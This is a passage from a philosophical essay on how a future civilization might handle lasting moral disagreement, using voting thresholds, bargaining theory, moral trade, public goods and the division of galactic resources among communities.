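A high enough threshold prevents outright contradictions. In the example, no consistent person can answer yes to both premises and no to the conclusion, so each person rejects at least one of the majority's three answers. If more than two thirds accepted each answer, fewer than a third would reject each, and there would be fewer rejections than people, which is impossible when everyone rejects at least one. By the same reasoning, a contradiction that needs ten claims can't arise if each claim requires more than 90 per cent support. A civilization therefore needs a higher threshold the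 more closely its moral questions depend on one another.

But a threshold doesn't guarantee that most people accept what follows from the settled answers. If 70 per cent accept each of two premises, as few as 40 per cent may accept both. A civilization that settled the premises in different centuries and then treated them as fixed could end up with a plan that most people had always rejected. It should therefore vote on each irreversible plan as a whole, even if it has already settled every question the plan depends on. Unanimity avoids the problem, since if everyone accepts the premises and is consistent, everyone must accept the conclusion.

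### Partial verdicts in court

When a jury in a US federal court agrees on some charges but not others, it may return verdicts on those it has agreed on, and the government may retry the defendant on the rest.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Blueford v. Arkansas* (2012) shows why it matters when a partial verdict becomes final. The foreperson told the judge that the jurors were unanimous against convicting the defendant on two murder charges but couldn't agree about manslaughter. The jury deliberated further without reaching a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial. The Court held that the state could try him again on all the charges, because the jurors could have reconsidered murder after the foreperson spoke. A civilization could similarly treat its agreement on one question as provisional while it debates related ones, since an argument about consciousness might change people's minds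 about torture.

Courts can also tolerate more inconsistency than a civilization can. In *Dunn v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court allowed a conviction to stand although it seemed to conflict with the jury's acquittals on other charges. A court can carry out each verdict separately, but a civilization can't both fill a galaxy with simple minds and keep it free of them. When a jury can't agree on a charge, the defendant remains unconvicted of it. A civilization has no comparably neutral default for the galaxy, because on some moral views leaving it empty would be one of the worst options.

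### Would the settled part be enough?

Sen argues that people can recognize and remove clear injustices without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. Boot (2011), in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice*, accepts this for flagrant injustices, which every reasonable theory condemns, but thinks it fails in many other cases. If one person has fewer resources and another has less welfare, nobody can say who is worse off without deciding how much resources and welfare each matter. People who have only a list of competing principles will therefore get conflicting directions beyond the obvious cases.

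A ranking also can't show by itself whether the best available option is acceptable. Estlund (2016) points out that calling slavery unjust divides societies into just and unjust ones, rather than only comparing them. The views in the first example agree that w and x are better than y and z, but all four plans might still be bad. A civilization can partly deal with this by including further deliberation among the options, and taking an irreversible step only if every remaining view ranks that step above further deliberation.

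Steps that seem good on almost any moral view might pass this test. In the 80,000 Hours interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill's examples included better empirical knowledge, more empathy and more cooperation. Preventing extinction is another candidate, although Ord suggests making even that commitment very hard to overturn rather than strictly permanent.

The entry *Long reflection* reports a more serious objection, that humanity could hardly make itself safe without first making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and settling space. If so, people would need partial answers to some of the hardest questions before the reflection had properly begun.

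The value of a partial verdict depends on what would happen without it. Suppose every moral view agrees that there is a 20 per cent chance of a terrible future worth −1 and an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 0.5. Ruling out the terrible future raises the expected value from 0.2 to 0.5, and nobody has to decide which moral view is right. People should not put off a gain like this until they have settled the remaining questions.

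Yet each view's ideal future might be worth 1, so half of the possible value would still depend on what people did with the galaxy. If small differences about which experiences are best matter as much as Forethought believes, one group's ideal could be worth only 0.02 to another. Even if both groups agreed on every harm to avoid, nearly all the value each hoped for could still depend on how they answered the questions they had left open.

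## How should groups that never agree bargain?

Suppose two communities, one utilitarian and one humanist, have deliberated for centuries and settled every disagreement they could. The utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, so each additional galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. The humanists want thriving human societies, and their first few galaxies matter far more to them than later ones. Neither community expects to persuade the other, but both would rather reach a deal than leave the galaxies empty or fight over them.

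Economists call this a bargaining problem. It consists of the possible agreements, each described by the utility it would give each party, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than the disagreement point, so bargaining is useful only if some agreement is better than that point for everyone. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for each such problem.

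### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed a solution based on conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. In their modern form, there are four:

1. **Efficiency.** No available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
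3. **Independence of scale.** Changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility makes no difference to the outcome.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some options disappear but the chosen one is still available, the rule still chooses it.

Only one rule meets all four. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one, the rule picks the outcome with the largest value of

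(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose the utilitarians get a share x of all resources, for a utility of x, and the humanists get the rest, for a utility of √(1−x). If both get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is x√(1−x), which is largest when x is 2/3. At an equal split, moving one percentage point to the utilitarians would raise their utility by 2 per cent and lower the humanists' by only about 1 per cent. When x is 2/3, the gain and the loss would both be about 1.5 per cent.

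Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, found a different rule by replacing the fourth condition. Their condition is roughly that neither party should end up worse off when new options appear and the most each could hope for stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose two parties can have utilities of 0.7 each, or one can have 1 and the other 0, or they can hold a lottery between these outcomes. The Nash solution gives each 0.7. If a new option then offers 1 to the first party and 0.6 to the second, the Nash solution switches to it, and the second party's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.6 even though all the old options remain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would raise both to about 0.71.

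Their rule gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. If m₁ and m₂ are the most each party could get from any deal the other would accept, the rule picks the efficient outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Each community could get a utility of at most 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1−x), which gives the utilitarians about 62 per cent of the resources. This result depends on extreme options that neither side expects to get. If a treaty barred the utilitarians from taking more than 70 per cent, their share would fall to about 50 per cent, whereas the Nash solution would still give them two thirds. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a community therefore has a reason not to give up its most extreme demands.

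Both solutions share the third condition, so nobody has to compare how strongly the two communities care about the outcome. This is useful when they have no common scale, but it also means a community with everything at stake gets no more than one that hardly cares.

Both rules also give the humanists less because they are easier to satisfy. If they valued each additional galaxy as much as the one before, they would get half. They would also get half if they pretended to and the utilitarians believed them. Forethought points out that timing can matter for a similar reason, since people who become very rich may have only unlimited wants left once they satisfy their modest ones.

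### What happens without a deal?

If, without a deal, the utilitarians would get a utility of 0.3 and the humanists would still get nothing, the utilitarians' share rises to about 77 per cent under the Nash solution and 73 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The utilitarians get this larger share without having to carry out their alternative, because the humanists know they could.

The table gives the Nash solution for five possible disagreement points. The figures for continued deliberation are assumptions about how much each community expects to lose by waiting.

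| If bargaining fails | Utilitarians' utility | Humanists' utility | Utilitarians' share in the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status quo:** the humanists keep the 9% of resources they already use, and the rest stays empty | 0 | 0.30 | 53% |
| **Continued deliberation:** people keep talking, and the humanists mind the delay less | 0.20 | 0.50 | 50% |
| **Equal shares:** each community gets half | 0.50 | 0.71 | 50% |
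| **Random choice:** a coin toss gives one community everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 63% |
| **Conflict:** a war destroys half the resources, and the utilitarians have an 80% chance of winning the rest | 0.40 | 0.14 | 75% |

The status quo favors people who are content with it. Continued deliberation favors people who are patient and those who expect to win the argument eventually. Equal shares favor small communities, since a view held by a tenth of the population gets as much as any other. Equal shares also leave nothing to bargain over in this simple example, although communities that start with separate shares can still trade.

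A random choice favors people who don't mind risk. The humanists value a 50 per cent chance of getting all the resources no more than a guaranteed quarter of them, so they will give up a lot to avoid a coin toss. If each view's chance of winning matched its share of the population, larger communities would do better. A utilitarian minority of 20 per cent would get about 28 per cent of the resources.

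The threat of conflict favors the strong, and it can also make a deal impossible. Suppose two sides could fight a war over 100 units of resources, and the war would destroy ten. Each side values every unit equally and thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the remaining 90. Each then expects 63 units from fighting, and no division of the 100 units gives both sides that much.

Calling something the default does not make it the disagreement point. If the utilitarians could get a utility of 0.6 by fighting, they would reject the 0.5 they get from equal shares unless someone could stop them from fighting.

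### Choosing the default before people know their views

Once the communities know what they believe, each will argue for the default that suits it. In the table, the utilitarians' share ranges from 50 to 75 per cent depending on the default. The July 2023 proposal avoids some of this conflict by having people agree on a default at the start of the reflection. Someone who doesn't yet know whether she will end up a utilitarian or a humanist can't design the default to favor her own side, so she has a reason to choose one she could accept as either. Rawls similarly argued that people should choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society.

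But people at the start of a long reflection would know more than this. They would already have moral opinions, and those who expected theirs to remain popular would prefer a default that favored larger groups. Powerful groups would know that they were powerful. People choosing early would also have less information than later generations, and they couldn't consult communities that don't exist yet. They could let later generations amend the default, but only with the consent of every large community, so that none of them could rewrite it after learning whom it favored.

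### When a group prefers the fallback

Even a fair default can interfere with deliberation. Suppose another century of debate has a 40 per cent chance of persuading everyone to adopt the utilitarian plan and a 40 per cent chance of persuading everyone to adopt the humanist one. Otherwise the default applies. Each community judges these results by its present values, so its own plan is worth 1 and the other's is worth 0. If the default is worth d to a community, an open debate is worth 0.4 + 0.2d. But the community can guarantee itself d by refusing to concede anything, and this is better for it whenever d is above 0.5.

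The utilitarians pass that threshold when the default gives them more than half of the resources, and the humanists pass it when they get more than a quarter. To avoid giving either side a reason to stop listening and block agreement, the default must give the utilitarians at most half and the humanists at most a quarter, which leaves at least a quarter unused.

A wasteful default encourages people to keep an open mind, but it does more damage if the debate fails anyway. Making the waste temporary would partly solve this problem. After a failed debate, each community could settle a few nearby stars and leave everything else untouched until they try again. A community would then gain little by blocking agreement, and the delay would put few galaxies out of reach.

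People can block agreement without lying about their opinions, by not reading the other side's best arguments or by sending negotiators who have never changed their minds. So if some of those who disagree are better off under the default, a civilization should be careful about treating persistent disagreement as evidence that no moral truth exists. The anonymous coin-toss survey described earlier could show whether a community's members privately accept more than its leaders admit.

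### Making disagreement worse for others

A community can improve its position by making a failure to agree worse for the other side. Nash's original model excluded this, because neither party could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to include threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if bargaining fails. The parties then reach the Nash solution, with those commitments setting the disagreement point.

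The effect is easiest to see when two parties divide 100 units and value every unit equally. Each gets its fallback plus half of what remains, so the first party gets

50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the split. If both are 20, each party gets 50. The first party could commit to an action that, if bargaining failed, would lower its own fallback by 5 and the other party's by 20. The fallbacks would then be 15 and 0, and the first party would get 57.5. If the second party made a matching commitment, both fallbacks would be −5 and each party would get 50 again, but failure would be much worse for both. With a 10 per cent chance that the talks break down by accident, each party's expected result would be 44.5, down from 47 without the commitments.

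In Nash's model, the parties understand each other perfectly and always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat. Real parties can misjudge what the other side will accept, or carry out one threat to make the next more believable.

Forethought distinguishes threats from ordinary trade by their effect on the recipient. Both sides of a trade can be glad they met. But if Bob cares about animals and Alice threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources, Bob will probably wish Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

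Threats that people carry out could destroy much of the future's value even if they are rare. On some moral views, bad things count for more than good things, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce. If 1 per cent of all resources went to carrying out threats, and each unit used this way did 100 times as much harm as a unit used elsewhere did good, the harm would slightly outweigh all the good. Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing.

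Forethought doubts that every group would agree to a law against threats, or that such a law would last. Researchers have published little about threats because learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely, and Forethought has not studied them closely. It still concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if they must give up other things they value.

Another remedy is to base any settlement on the fallbacks that existed before anyone made a threat. In the example, both parties would get 50 whatever they threatened, so neither would gain by threatening. This works only if an outsider can work out what those fallbacks were and enforce the result. A community could also commit in advance to refusing all demands backed by threats. This removes the reward for threatening if others believe the commitment, but makes them more likely to carry out their threats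 if they don't.

The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed limiting the harm from threats with what he calls surrogate goals. Someone adopts an additional goal, such as preventing the creation of some harmless object, and cares about it enough that others will threaten it instead of her original values. If they carry out a threat, little of value is lost. She may still have to make concessions, and the method fails if nobody believes she cares about the new goal.

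### A parliament for one person

Philosophers have also applied bargaining to a single person who is unsure which moral view is right. Bostrom suggested in 2006 that she imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and he developed the idea with Ord. Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates it with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare, 30 also care about vertebrates, and 10 care about all animals. The other 20 hold that eating pork is always wrong.

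Kira would eat the pie if she followed the view she finds most plausible, and the clams if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, which is few delegates' favorite but which none strongly objects to.

Newberry and Ord propose a voting rule that encourages such compromises. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. Under that rule, even the ten delegates who care about all animals could have a 10 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, so the others have a reason to offer them something. But the option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids randomly choosing something that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord accept that real politicians would notice the deception. Communities bargaining over the galaxies would notice it too, so they would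 have to accept a real lottery or do without its incentive to compromise.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with the Nash solution. To give more weight to more plausible views, they raise each view's gain to the power of the person's credence in it:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Splitting a view into two identical versions makes no difference, because a gain raised to the power of 0.1 and multiplied by itself equals that gain raised to the power of 0.2. Communities could use the same formula, with each community's share of the population as its exponent, and none could then gain by dividing into two groups that want the same thing. If the utilitarians were a fifth of the population and both fallbacks were zero, they would get a third of the resources.

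The formula works better when it covers several questions at once. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The table shows how the two views score each combination of choices, with the utilitarian score first.

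| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives an average score of zero on both views. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let two die and help prevent extinction, which scores 9 on both. She then follows each view on the question that matters more according to that view. Communities should likewise negotiate over a whole package where they can, though a package covering every future decision would be too complicated for anyone to assess.

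When views inside one person's head fail to agree, nothing real happens, so she has to choose what counts as the result, called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the lowest score each view gives to any option, the average result of following a view picked at random, and doing nothing. Using the lowest scores can cause trouble, as in another of their examples, where Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally.

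| Proposal | Score if all sentient animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah finds both views equally plausible and nobody submits the rat proposal, the lowest scores on the two views are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to fund the disease program. If someone does submit it, the lowest score on the first view falls to −50 and the solution switches to the cash, although neither view favors the rat proposal. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that another option beats on one view and at least matches on the other. In a negotiation between communities, one side could use the same flaw to gain by proposing something dreadful.

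A bad enough disagreement point can outweigh a person's credences. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident in one view and 1 per cent confident in another, and each view's best option scores 1 on that view and 0 on the other. If disagreement scores −200 on the first view and 0 on the second, the Nash solution is the option that is best on the second view.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer averaging the views' scores over bargaining between the views. One reason is that the Nash solution can depend on whether someone considers her choices together or separately. Another is that it may treat dividing a charitable budget between two causes as no better than giving everything to one chosen at random.

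### One uncertain person and two opposed groups

Two different civilizations can have the same average credences. In one, everybody is 70 per cent confident in humanism and 30 per cent confident in utilitarianism. In the other, 70 per cent of people are certain of humanism and 30 per cent are certain of utilitarianism. Only the second civilization has a conflict. In the first, everyone can support the same plan, and a good argument against utilitarianism could reduce its weight to zero without anyone losing a share they were entitled to. In the second, overruling the utilitarians would defeat 30 per cent of the population, who might resist.

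A view's share of the population is also a poor guide to how plausible it is, since its followers may all have gone to the same schools. And a person deciding between moral views can choose any disagreement point, while groups have to use what would really happen if they failed to agree, or whatever default someone can enforce.

In practice, most members of each community would be unsure which moral view is right. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) explores giving each view a share of a person's resources in proportion to her credence in it. A community could use a similar method to decide what to ask for before it negotiates with others. A humanist community with some credence in utilitarianism would then lose less, by its own standards, from a deal that gave the utilitarians more.

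### Does bargaining reward power instead of truth?

Neither solution depends on whether a party's moral view is correct. Suppose slave owners and the people they enslave bargain over 100 units of resources, which both value equally. The owners would keep 60 if the talks failed, and the enslaved people would get nothing. The Nash solution gives the owners 80 and the enslaved people 20. The owners do well only because they already hold power, and the enslaved people may sign because the alternative is worse.

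Defenders of bargaining can reply that it is meant for disputes that argument has failed to settle, and that a fight would reward power even more. They can also argue that the owners had no right to their 60 units, in which case an arbitrator could set both fallbacks at zero and each side would get 50. But that requires judging that slavery is wrong, so the parties must settle some moral questions before they bargain over the rest. A partial verdict could do this by ruling out the worst options in advance, so that nobody can demand concessions for giving them up.

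Bargaining also leaves out anyone who can't negotiate. Chickens and people who haven't been born have no fallback that others must improve on. Trustees could negotiate for them, with a vote and a guaranteed minimum. But someone would have to decide which beings deserve a trustee, and communities that disagree about the moral status of simple minds would disagree about that too.

An arbitrator may set fairer terms, but they may not last if the stronger group can do better by leaving. The weaker group may then have to accept an unequal deal to avoid a war. It should try to limit the deal to steps that people can later undo, because the balance of power may change and its acceptance of the deal is no evidence that the terms are right.

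## Should resources be divided among communities with different values?

Communities that can't agree on one plan for the galaxies could divide them, with each carrying out its own plan in its part. In the 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill described a simple version that splits the universe into ten billion equal shares, gives one to each person alive, and lets people trade. He guessed that a share might be a thousand galaxies. On Ord's later estimate of what humanity can reach, each share would be two galaxies, with about 100 billion stars in total.

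Dividing resources equally would be very different from dividing them according to present wealth. *If stars were given out today* calculates that if people's shares matched their current wealth, each of the 26 people worth more than 50 billion dollars would own the equivalent of about five million Milky Ways.

MacAskill thought equal division with trade would probably turn out well, but he wasn't sure anyone could enforce it far into the future. He also worried that if there is a correct moral view, "maybe a lot of people miss that", in which case most of the universe would go to people who were wrong about what to do with it.

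### When a small share is enough

Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one moral view, 40 per cent hold another, and one of the two is correct. Suppose also that the value of the future is proportional to the share of resources controlled by people with the correct view. A majority vote that gives the winners all the resources would achieve all of the possible value if the majority is right and none if it is wrong. Dividing resources equally among people would achieve 60 per cent of that value if the majority is right and 40 per cent if it is wrong. If the majority has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the vote has an expected value of 0.70 and division has an expected value of 0.54. On these assumptions, division is better only when the majority is more likely to be wrong than right.

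Division does much better when people can achieve most of what they value with few resources. If each community could achieve 99 per cent of the possible value, by its own standards, with a tenth of all resources, division would achieve at least that much whichever community's view is correct. A lottery that gave everything to one community would be much worse, because the community with the correct view might get nothing.

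MacAskill's worry is therefore most serious if, on the correct view, using more resources is always better, and hardly anyone holds that view. If one person in a thousand holds it, dividing resources achieves about 0.1 per cent of the possible value before any trade. Forethought recommends giving at least a small share to every view that a small share would satisfy, since this takes very little from everyone else.

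### Trading for moral reasons

People can improve on their original shares by trading. Ord discussed such trades in his 2015 paper "Moral Trade". In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

The gains from dividing resources can be very large when communities want different things. If most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Both might then get nearly everything they hoped for. Communities can also trade when they differ in how much they want rocky planets, how close to Earth they want to stay, or how long they are willing to wait. A community that doesn't mind risk might accept a distant galaxy that aliens may already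 occupy.

Communities that want the same resources may be able to share them by creating a "hybrid good", which both value highly. Suppose one community values only bliss, another values only wisdom, and each owns a galaxy. If each fills its own galaxy with what it values, each gets a value of 1. If minds that are both blissful and wise are 90 per cent as good by each community's standards, filling both galaxies with them gives each community 1.8.

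Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that when two communities with equal resources jointly fund a compromise between their ideals, each can at most double what it would achieve alone. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on a hundred moral views at once, which probably doesn't exist. Even between two communities, a compromise helps both only if it achieves more than half of the ideal on each view. Communities that worship different gods may find no such compromise, and each might gain more by trading with environmentalists.

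The two utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are best have the same problem. Deliberation that brings people's views closer together could therefore reduce their gains from trade, if they end up wanting all the same resources for slightly different purposes.

### A good that nobody will pay for alone

Suppose a thousand communities each hold one unit of resources. If a community spends its unit on its own project, the project is worth 1 to that community and nothing to the others. If it spends the unit on a common good, such as flourishing civilizations that everyone is glad exist, the result is worth 0.01 to every community.

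| Other communities that pay | Value to a community that pays | Value to one that keeps its unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| 500 | 5.01 | 6.00 |
| 999 | 10.00 | 10.99 |

A community is better off by 0.99 if it keeps its unit, whatever the others do. But if they all keep their units, each ends up with 1, when each could have had 10 if they had all given them up. Trades between pairs don't help, because two communities that both give up their units get only 0.02 each.

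The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives an example with the same numbers in *Moral public goods*. A kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. An extra coin does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so giving away a coin is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. If a tax takes one coin from every noble and gives the money to peasants, each noble loses one coin and gets a result he values at ten.

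Forethought applies the idea to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as a good that they all value, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a thousand times as much value by her own standards. So people who are mostly selfish could still choose to spend nearly everything on a good they all care about slightly.

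The result depends on how many people own the resources. If only 50 communities held the thousand units, each could get 20 from its own projects but only 10 from the common good, so they would have no reason to cooperate. Forethought therefore favors distributing power widely, as long as people can coordinate. But it notes that some people might spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes however much good the money does, in which case coordination wouldn't lead them to spend more.

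### Contracts or taxes?

The thousand communities could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign. No community could then benefit without contributing, but one refusal would void the contract. Even if each community independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all thousand signed would be only about 37 per cent.

If a contract needs only 900 signatures, a community can do better by leaving the others to sign. Suppose each of the other 999 communities independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing. The remaining community has about a 4 per cent chance of providing the deciding signature, which would raise its own result from 1 to 9. But there is about a 49 per cent chance that the contract will succeed without it, in which case signing would lower its result by 0.99. The expected gain from signing is 0.34 and the expected loss is 0.48, so the community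 should refuse.

Advanced technology could make contracts easier to enforce, but people might still have an incentive to let others pay for the common good. Forethought points out that they might even change their own values to stop caring about the common good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. It tentatively concludes that taxes are the best available way to raise the money.

Forethought also considers a method that needs no enforcement, in which people treat their own choices as evidence of what others who reason like them will choose. In the example, a community would have reason to pay if deciding to pay made it about ten percentage points more confident that each of the others would pay too. This relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, which holds that evidence about others' decisions can be a reason to act even if one can't influence them.

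Taxes can fund the wrong things. Suppose 200 of the thousand communities share a religion, and each values a unit spent on temples at 0.1. If each spends one unit on temples, each gets 20 units of value, so they would prefer temples to the good that everyone shares. Forethought warns that a coalition might also pay for something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. A government with the power to tax every community could also impose the majority's values on the rest, which dividing resources was meant to prevent.

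### The right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a much weaker government in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ too much for any single world to be best for everyone, as the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023) explains. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) quotes his thought experiment, in which you imagine a world to live in, but everyone in it can also imagine another world and leave for it. Your world will last only if its other inhabitants would rather stay, so it can't depend on unwilling servants.

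Nozick's practical version has many communities that people join voluntarily. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes that some could be highly illiberal. A minimal state would prevent the communities from attacking one another and protect everyone's right to leave. But Nozick thought no larger state could be justified, so he would not let the state tax people to pay for a moral public good. Without such a tax, the thousand communities would have to find a contract that works or settle for a value of 1 each.

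Scott Alexander imagines a more active shared government in his Slate Star Codex blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). People with similar values start colonies on newly discovered islands. The government bans war between colonies, stops pollution that harms other islands, and collects taxes. Each community decides how much outside media to admit. Anyone who wants to leave can ask a government office for free transport, and the government severely punishes any community that tries to stop them.

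Alexander recognizes that a right to leave does little for a child who doesn't know she has it, or who has learned that leaving would be a betrayal. His government therefore enforces strict laws on raising children. Every child must also take a class in which a government representative describes the other communities and how to reach them. The class is an exception to the rule that communities control what information they let in, and some parents would see it as an attack on their way of life.

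The right to leave would be harder to protect across galaxies than between islands. Someone might need millions of years to reach another community, and the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off distant groups of galaxies from one another. People who leave Alexander's communities can also found new ones on uninhabited land, but no such land would be left if people had already divided up the whole universe. A civilization could reserve some nearby galaxies for people who leave.

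### Suffering inside a community's share

Suppose a community uses its share to create minds that suffer, because its members think hardship makes a life noble. The minds can't leave, and they have nothing to trade. Other communities could pay to have them treated better. Forethought thinks a minority who cared about digital minds could achieve a lot this way if treating them well was cheap. But payment would also encourage people to extract money by threatening cruelty.

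A ban would avoid this, but it must rest on a principle that doesn't let communities ban everything they dislike. Slate Star Codex distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one, which also covers indirect harms such as damage to a society's morals. The loose principle brings back the struggle to control how other people live. If outsiders' distress counted as harm, hedonists and humanists could each demand that the other change how they live. The strict principle could justify the ban if it protected the suffering minds themselves, but people would first have to agree that such minds can suffer.

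Someone who cares most about preventing suffering may think that no number of galaxies of her own could make up for torture in someone else's galaxy. She might give up her whole share in return for a ban on torture. Most communities should accept this trade, since they don't plan to torture anyone and would gain resources.

### New people and fast-growing groups

MacAskill's proposal gives a share to each person alive at the time of the division. Animals and anyone born later would get nothing. A right to leave would not protect digital minds whose designers had made them content to serve.

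Giving every new person an equal share of resources would reward communities for creating people. Suppose two communities start with a million members each, and one doubles every generation while the other stays the same size. After five generations, the first would have 97 per cent of the people and so 97 per cent of the resources. A community that could copy digital minds might grow this much in days.

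A civilization could keep communities from gaining resources through population growth by making each one provide for new members from its own share. After a community's population doubled five times, each member would have a thirty-second of what each founder had, and outsiders would lose nothing. But children would have less because of their parents' decision. If people who leave can't take resources with them, they will also depend on another community for support. Using the reserve to support people who leave, but not every newborn, would help them without directly rewarding population growth.

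Communities can also grow by saving. Forethought observes that people who care as much about the distant future as about the present will tend to save more, and could eventually control most wealth. If two communities start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 2 per cent a year while the other's grows by 1 per cent, the first will be about 138 times as rich after 500 years. Preventing this would mean restricting voluntary trade and saving, but allowing it could leave one community powerful enough to ignore the shared rules. One compromise would let communities buy galaxies but not votes or control of the body that enforces the rules.

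### Do common rules bring back the disagreement?

Dividing resources still requires rules that everyone follows, and each rule raises questions on which communities may disagree.

| Rule | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Communities may not attack one another. | Does sending persuasive AI advisers count as an attack? |
| Nobody may torture a mind. | Which minds can suffer? |
| Anyone may leave, and every child learns this. | How far may parents shape a child's values? |
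| Communities provide for the people they create. | What do the creators of a mind owe it? |
| Everyone pays for common goods. | Which goods are common enough? |

Some of the original disagreement therefore returns in a smaller form. Hedonists and preference theorists can agree to ban torture without agreeing on the ideal life, so a minimum set of rules could be a partial verdict. They don't have to settle every question about which minds can suffer. Suppose protecting simple minds would reduce what a community could achieve by 1 per cent, while failing to protect them would be 50 times as bad as that loss if they were conscious. Protection would then be worthwhile for anyone who thought there was more than a 2 per cent chance that the minds were conscious.

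Dividing resources does not resolve the disagreement when one community's ideal future is another's idea of torture, or when a community thinks that settling space is wrong. Any rule for resolving such a dispute favors one side. Forethought also warns that a majority could ban things it hardly cares about but a minority values highly. Communities could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who proposes a ban to identify someone the activity would harm, other than outsiders who merely disapprove of it.

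Rules would also have to work where no central government could respond in time. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, and settlers might take such a system with them. But any mistakes in unbreakable rules would be permanent. A safer approach is to begin with a few nearby stars, let each community run its own part for several thousand years, and change the rules if children can't leave or minds suffer unnoticed. Such a short delay would put hardly any galaxies out of reach, so communities have time to test the rules before they divide the rest.
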